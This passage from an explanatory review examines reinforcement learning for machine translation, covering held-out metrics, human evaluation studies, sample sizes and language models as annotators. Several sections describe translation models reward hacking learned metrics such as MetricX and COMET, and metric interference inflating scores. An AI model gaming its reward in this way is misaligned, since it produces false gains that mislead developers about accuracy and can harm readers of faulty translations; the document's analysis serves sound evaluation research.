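A held-out metric is a score that is not used in the reward. If the reward rises while the held-out metric falls, developers have a reason to stop training or inspect the translations. BLEURT served as the held-out metric in He and colleagues' experiments and revealed wrong-language output that COMET had not detected.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a broader comparison for speech translation from English into Chinese. They trained one model with each of six rewards, without rewarding a short delay, and scored every model with COMET, MetricX, BLEURT and BLEU. Two of the rewards were COMET and MetricX. The other four were language models prompted or trained to grade translations, including one that marked errors in the style of MQM and one that imitated VIP, a human evaluation protocol.

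The MQM-style judge, the VIP imitation, MetricX and COMET gave similar results as rewards, with MetricX slightly ahead on most scores. MetricX also did best when humans evaluated all four under the VIP protocol, ahead of the reward designed to imitate that protocol.

Agreement among metrics can still be misleading. The full system used MetricX as its quality reward. At a delay of about 1.5 seconds, its COMET score rose by up to 7 points and its BLEURT score by up to 4. BLEU did not improve, and a check using the language model Gemini as a judge strengthened Ouyang and colleagues' suspicion of reward hacking. They add that MetricX sometimes favours fluency over accuracy.

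COMET, BLEURT and MetricX were all trained on human ratings, many of them collected at WMT, so they may penalise the same translation errors too lightly. If they do, a held-out metric will also show part of a false gain. How much it shows depends on how strongly the metrics' errors are correlated, as a variation on the earlier calculation shows.

In that calculation, keeping the best of eight samples raised both quality and the reward's error by about 1.01. If a held-out metric has errors of the same size, its average score rises as follows:

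| Correlation between the two metrics' errors | Rise in held-out metric | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 |

The held-out score can rise when quality falls. If further training lowers quality by 0.5 but increases the reward's error by 2, a metric with a correlation of 0.5 gains 1 from the shared error, so its score rises by 0.5 overall.

The best check is therefore one that fails in different ways from the reward, which is a particular concern for systems that cover many languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Meta models for more than 1,600 languages. Some of the models went through reinforcement learning after ordinary training. The paper notes that BLEU and chrF++ fail to measure whether a translation conveys the meaning, and that learned metrics without references need careful calibration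 in languages of different types. The evaluation therefore uses chrF, MetricX, human judgements and a new quality estimation model.

The two kinds of score complement each other, whether developers combine them in a reward or use one to check the other. chrF gives low scores to wrong-language output and stock phrases, while MetricX can give an accurate paraphrase a high score. Neither reliably detects an error in the leaflet's dose.

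Developers also have to use a held-out metric to make decisions during training. Ouyang and colleagues trained for up to 700 steps and kept the version with the highest reward for quality on validation data. The reward keeps rising during overoptimisation, so selecting the version this way cannot guard against it. Selecting by another metric would be safer, but developers who compare enough versions will eventually favour that metric's errors too. The final test therefore needs a metric that they haven't used for training or selection.

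## What human evaluation shows

Learned metrics can share blind spots, so only people can establish whether a higher reward means a more accurate translation. Their answer depends on what researchers ask them. A rater who prefers one version of the leaflet sentence may have noticed that the dose is right, or may just find the wording smoother.

### Google's 2016 system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google researchers describe the neural network they compared with the phrase-based system then used by Google Translate. They first trained it by maximum likelihood, then maximised a mixed objective:

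0.017 × log-likelihood of the human translation + expected reward

The weight of 0.017 is less extreme than it looks, because the log-probability of a long sentence can easily be −30, while the reward lies between 0 and 1.

The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. It compares runs of one to four tokens, calculating the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output and the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference. The score is the lower of the two. With translation A as the reference, B (50 mg) scores 19/26 = 0.73, the accurate version with "never with alcohol" scores 17/26 = 0.65, and C, which omits the warning, scores 10/26 = 0.38. GLEU therefore penalises omissions heavily but, like BLEU, gives the wrong dose a higher score than a harmless paraphrase.

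Reinforcement learning raised English–French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models, but English–German BLEU fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60. Indirect evidence suggests that the English–French model also omitted less of the source. Adjusting beam search to favour longer translations that cover the whole source raised BLEU on development data from 30.3 to as much as 31.4 before reinforcement learning, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 afterwards. The researchers infer that the model had already learned not to omit or repeat source content. This is plausible, since GLEU penalises both, but they did not count omissions.

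In the human test, raters fluent in both languages saw four French translations of each of 500 examples side by side. They scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (consistent meaning and correct grammar). Each neural system in this test combined eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
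| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.82 |

The raters did not confirm the gain in BLEU. The researchers suggest that 500 examples may have been too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU may have been too small to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. By a rough calculation, a sample of this size could have hidden only a small improvement. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence has a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error is about 0.09 points. The true change would then lie between −0.11 and +0.07, and even +0.07 is a fifth of the remaining gap to the human translations.

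The scale also combines meaning with grammar, so a small loss of fluency could have hidden a small gain in accuracy. Because it was unclear whether reinforcement learning improved real quality, the researchers left it out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

### BLEURT as a reward

If BLEU was the problem, a metric closer to human judgement should do better. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, tested this on translation from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each sentence, beam search produced ten candidates, and a reward (either BLEURT or smoothed BLEU) identified the best and the worst. Training then minimised

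max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

where s is the translation model's own score for a candidate. The loss is zero once the model scores the best candidate higher than the worst by the margin m. This is a ranking method rather than REINFORCE, but it also trains on the model's own output.

With BLEURT as the reward, Japanese–English BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. To find out whether the translations had improved, Shu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare them separately on coverage (how much of the source's information the translation kept), adequacy (whether it introduced unrelated meaning) and fluency (how natural it was). Three workers judged each of the 50 comparisons for each pair of models in German, Russian and Japanese. The table combines the languages and gives the share of comparisons that each model won by majority vote; the rest were ties.

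| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward v. starting model | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
| BLEU reward v. starting model | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT reward v. BLEU reward | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

The figures are too weak to support Shu and colleagues' conclusion that BLEURT training clearly improves coverage. With at most 150 comparisons, 23% wins and 17% losses means about 35 wins and 26 losses, and chance would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. Training on smoothed BLEU had the same six-point lead in coverage and a larger one in adequacy. The workers did not need to know the source language and mostly judged against a human translation, so they could overlook errors that also appeared in that translation.

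The study does show that a large fall in BLEU need not mean a large loss of accuracy. For Japanese, BLEU dropped by eight points, but workers preferred the BLEURT-trained model on coverage by 22% to 20% and the starting model on adequacy by 29% to 26%. The models also did not collapse into producing hotel reviews, which fits Yan and colleagues' finding that BLEURT was a safer reward for translation into English.

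Shu and colleagues constructed two translations that differed only in a surname, which was wrong in at least one of them, and BLEURT scored them very differently. If rare names affect the reward unpredictably, training may favour a translation with the wrong name.

### TranslateGemma

Google returned to reinforcement learning for TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models based on its Gemma 3 language models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the Google Translate Research Team first used likelihood training, largely on translations generated by Gemini, and then combined five rewards:

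- MetricX-24, used without a reference translation
- AutoMQM, a Gemma model trained on human error annotations to mark faulty passages and their severity
- chrF, with a machine-generated translation as the reference
- a language model that marks passages a native speaker would not write
- a general reward model covering reasoning and instruction following

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge score individual tokens, as in the token-level method of Ramos and colleagues. Training adds these scores to each token's advantage from the other rewards.

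Professional translators annotated errors in translations of news, social media and literary texts from WMT 2025, across ten language pairs. The same person evaluated every system's translation of a given document, so a strict rater worsened all the systems' scores alike. The table gives the average MQM penalties, where lower is better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
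|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

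The largest model improved in seven language pairs, stayed about the same in the two with German as the target, and got worse in Japanese–English. The team traced the decline to mistranslated names, even though other kinds of error became rarer. None of the five rewards measures the accuracy of names separately.

Gemma 3 had been through neither stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The gains and the errors in names could come from the likelihood training on Gemini's translations.

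### When a metric both guides and grades

TranslateGemma's automatic scores improved more than its human ones. The largest model's MetricX-24 score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 25, fell by 24%, from 4.04 to 3.09, and improved in all 55 language pairs tested. Averaged over the ten pairs in the table, the human penalty fell by 9%, or by 14% without Japanese–English. For English–German, MetricX fell from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators found no improvement. The automatic and human tests used different texts, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

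MetricX was not an independent measure of translation quality, because the team had already used it to choose source sentences and to pick the best of 128 Gemini translations for each before using it as a reward. If MetricX overrates a phrasing, that phrasing is more likely to enter the training data, then earns a high reward and raises the test score. Pombal and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the inflation of scores that occurs when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to guide a system and to evaluate it.

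Testing a model with a different metric from those used in training may not be enough. COMET-22 was not among TranslateGemma's rewards, but like MetricX it scored the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, by 83.5 to 83.1. The translators, however, penalised Gemma 3 less in seven of the ten language pairs and equally in another. Interference between related metrics could explain this reversal, but so could the harder texts in the human test, if the smaller model translates them less well.

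WMT 2025 produced a more prominent reversal. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The overall winner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), published before the human results, had warned that the automatic rankings might favour systems that use quality estimation or MBR decoding to choose their output.

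Shy-hunyuan-MT still did best among the entries that kept to the competition's restrictions, reaching the top group in that category for ten language pairs. The gap alone does not show what caused it. Training on a metric would produce it, as would using a metric to choose among candidate translations, or any other trait of the output that metrics overrate.

Easy test sets make the problem worse. *North Small Translate* (2026), a technical report from Cohere, describes a human evaluation of one strong system on the WMT 2024 and 2026 texts. For widely used languages, real errors on the 2024 set were so rare that differences in XCOMET scores depended more on the metric scoring certain words higher. The comparison between the two sets is approximate because the evaluations used partly different annotators and instructions, but it suggests that a small XCOMET gain by a strong model on the 2024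 set is poor evidence of greater accuracy.

WMT (2026), which meets in Budapest on 28 and 29 October, planned to rely less on metrics. In earlier years, a low automatic score could exclude a system from human evaluation. This year WMT planned to have human raters evaluate all systems except obvious failures, and compare translations with one another.

### The studies compared

The table covers the studies described so far in which people compared a model trained on a translation reward with one trained without it. Where two percentages are separated by "to", the first is the reward-trained model's wins.

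| Study | Question | Sample | Raters | Result | Accuracy scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2015 | Which is better? | 100 sentences | 2 people | 54% to 22%; 53% to 25% | No |
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016 | Overall score, 0–6 | 500 examples | Bilingual raters | 4.46 before, 4.44 after | No |
| Kong and colleagues, 2018 | Adequacy, 1–5 | 100 translations per system | 2 people | 3.31 before, 3.79 after | Yes |
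| Wang and Sennrich, 2020 | Fluency and adequacy, three points each | 500 translations per system in the main test | 2 native speakers of German | Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% and from 33% to 26% | Yes |
| Shu and colleagues, 2021 | Which has better adequacy, fluency, coverage? | Up to 150 comparisons | 3 crowd workers each | BLEURT reward: adequacy 24% to 22%, coverage 23% to 17% | Yes |
| He and colleagues, 2024 | Which is better? | English–Chinese, both directions | Professional translators | Better or equal in 92.5% and 87.3% | No |
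| Ramos and colleagues, 2024 | Overall score, 0–100 | 200 segments in the main test | 2 professional translators | Sentence-level reward: +2.3 and +3.4 points | No |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026 | MQM errors | WMT 2025 texts, 10 language pairs | Professional translators | Better in 7 pairs, level in 2, worse in 1 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Which is better? | 2 language pairs | Native speakers | 42% to 24%; 51% to 10% | No |
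| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, 2026 | Which is better? | 50 sentences in each of 4 languages | 1 bilingual speaker per language | Clear gain in Traditional Chinese only | No |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | Which is better? | 100 sentences | 3 professional translators | 54% to 30% against TowerInstruct, 41% to 47% against DeepSeek-R1 | No |

Only four of the eleven studies scored accuracy separately. The two with the clearest gains, by Kong and colleagues and by Wang and Sennrich, used models much weaker than current ones. Wang and Sennrich also tested theirs on unfamiliar kinds of text. None of these results shows how often translations contained wrong numbers or reversed negations.

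### How many translations a test needs

Whether such a sample can detect an improvement depends on how common the errors are. In one of Wang and Sennrich's comparisons, hallucinations fell from 33% to 26%, with 500 translations per system. The average rate is 29.5%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.295 × 0.705 / 500) ≈ 0.029

The observed difference, 0.07, is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a difference at least this large less than 2% of the time.

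A current model translating ordinary text makes far fewer serious errors. Suppose that training lowers the share of translations with a wrong number from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

translations per system, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)².

| Fall in the error rate | Translations needed per system |
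|---|---|
| 33% to 26% | 660 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

Halving a 1% error rate is a valuable improvement, but a study with a few hundred translations would probably miss it, and would probably miss a doubling too. Even if raters find no wrong numbers in 500 translations, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

Testing both systems on the same sentences can help, because the comparison then depends only on the sentences where one system makes the error and the other doesn't. In the best case, where training corrects half of the errors and introduces none, six corrections are enough for significance, and about 1,600 sentences give an 80% chance of finding them. If training also introduces new errors, the study needs more sentences.

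A better solution is to choose sentences in which the error can occur. If one sentence in ten contains a number, and wrong numbers occur only in those sentences, overall error rates of 1% and 0.5% become 10% and 5% among them. About 430 sentences per system are then enough, instead of 4,700. Kocmi and colleagues did something similar for WMT 2025, using a program to select texts that it predicted would be hard to translate. This raises the overall error rate but doesn't ensure that the texts contain many doses, names or negations.

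### What human raters miss

These calculations assume that raters find every error. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *MQM Re-Annotation* by having professional translators correct existing annotations of English–German and Chinese–English news translations. Some corrected their own earlier annotations, some a colleague's and some a program's.

When revising their own work, raters deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked. They also marked new ones, equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. When revising a colleague's work, they added 55% to 59%. A single reading therefore leaves many errors unmarked, although the study does not show how many of these were as serious as a wrong dose.

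When raters miss errors, a study needs more translations to detect the same improvement. If they notice only 70% of wrong numbers, a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% looks like a fall from 0.7% to 0.35%, and the study needs about 6,700 translations per system instead of 4,700.

Revision also made the professional raters agree more, but agreement remained low. Riley and colleagues compared which characters two annotations marked as wrong, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. Agreement was 0.31 to 0.35 between first annotations and 0.36 to 0.39 when both had been revised.

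Raters may also trust existing marks too much. Riley and colleagues inserted false error marks at places where none of three earlier raters had found a problem. Raters reviewing the annotations left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one rater accepted 79%.

### Language models as annotators

Language models could annotate thousands of translations cheaply, which would solve the problem of sample size if their annotations were reliable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with human annotators. The table shows agreement on three kinds of accuracy error and on untranslated text in the WMT 2023 data. Two marks match if they overlap and have the same category. A score of 1 is perfect agreement.

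| Category | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash and human | GPT-OSS-120B and human | DeepSeek-V3.1 and human | Qwen3.5-397B and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models come close to human agreement on mistranslations, but human agreement is low. All except Gemini do much worse on omissions and additions, so using one of them to test a reward against omissions could be misleading.

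Almaghout and colleagues also measured agreement on overall scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the results were below that threshold, both between humans and between humans and models, though Almaghout and colleagues add that it may be unrealistic for such a difficult task. Agreement was especially low for English–Maasai, a language pair with little data. Human evaluation may therefore be least dependable in the languages where automatic metrics are also weakest.

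Human annotators were clearly more reliable than language models in one case, translation into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations in the WMT 2025 data were in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety, and human raters followed them consistently, with an alpha above 0.90. The language models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right. A developer who relied on the models' scores would have missed this off-target failure, which several learned metrics also tend to miss.

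Language models can also report errors that aren't there. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering marked errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free. False alarms are a serious problem when real errors are rare. If a model wrongly flags 5% of correct translations, two systems with error rates of 1% and 0.5% appear to have rates of about 6.0% and 5.5%. Detecting that difference takes about 37,000 translations per system.

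Combining human and automatic annotation may work better. Riley and colleagues found that professional translators who started from a program's error marks agreed more closely with the revised human annotations than those who started without them. They also worked faster, by 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. They still found most of the errors themselves, adding roughly two for every one the program had marked.
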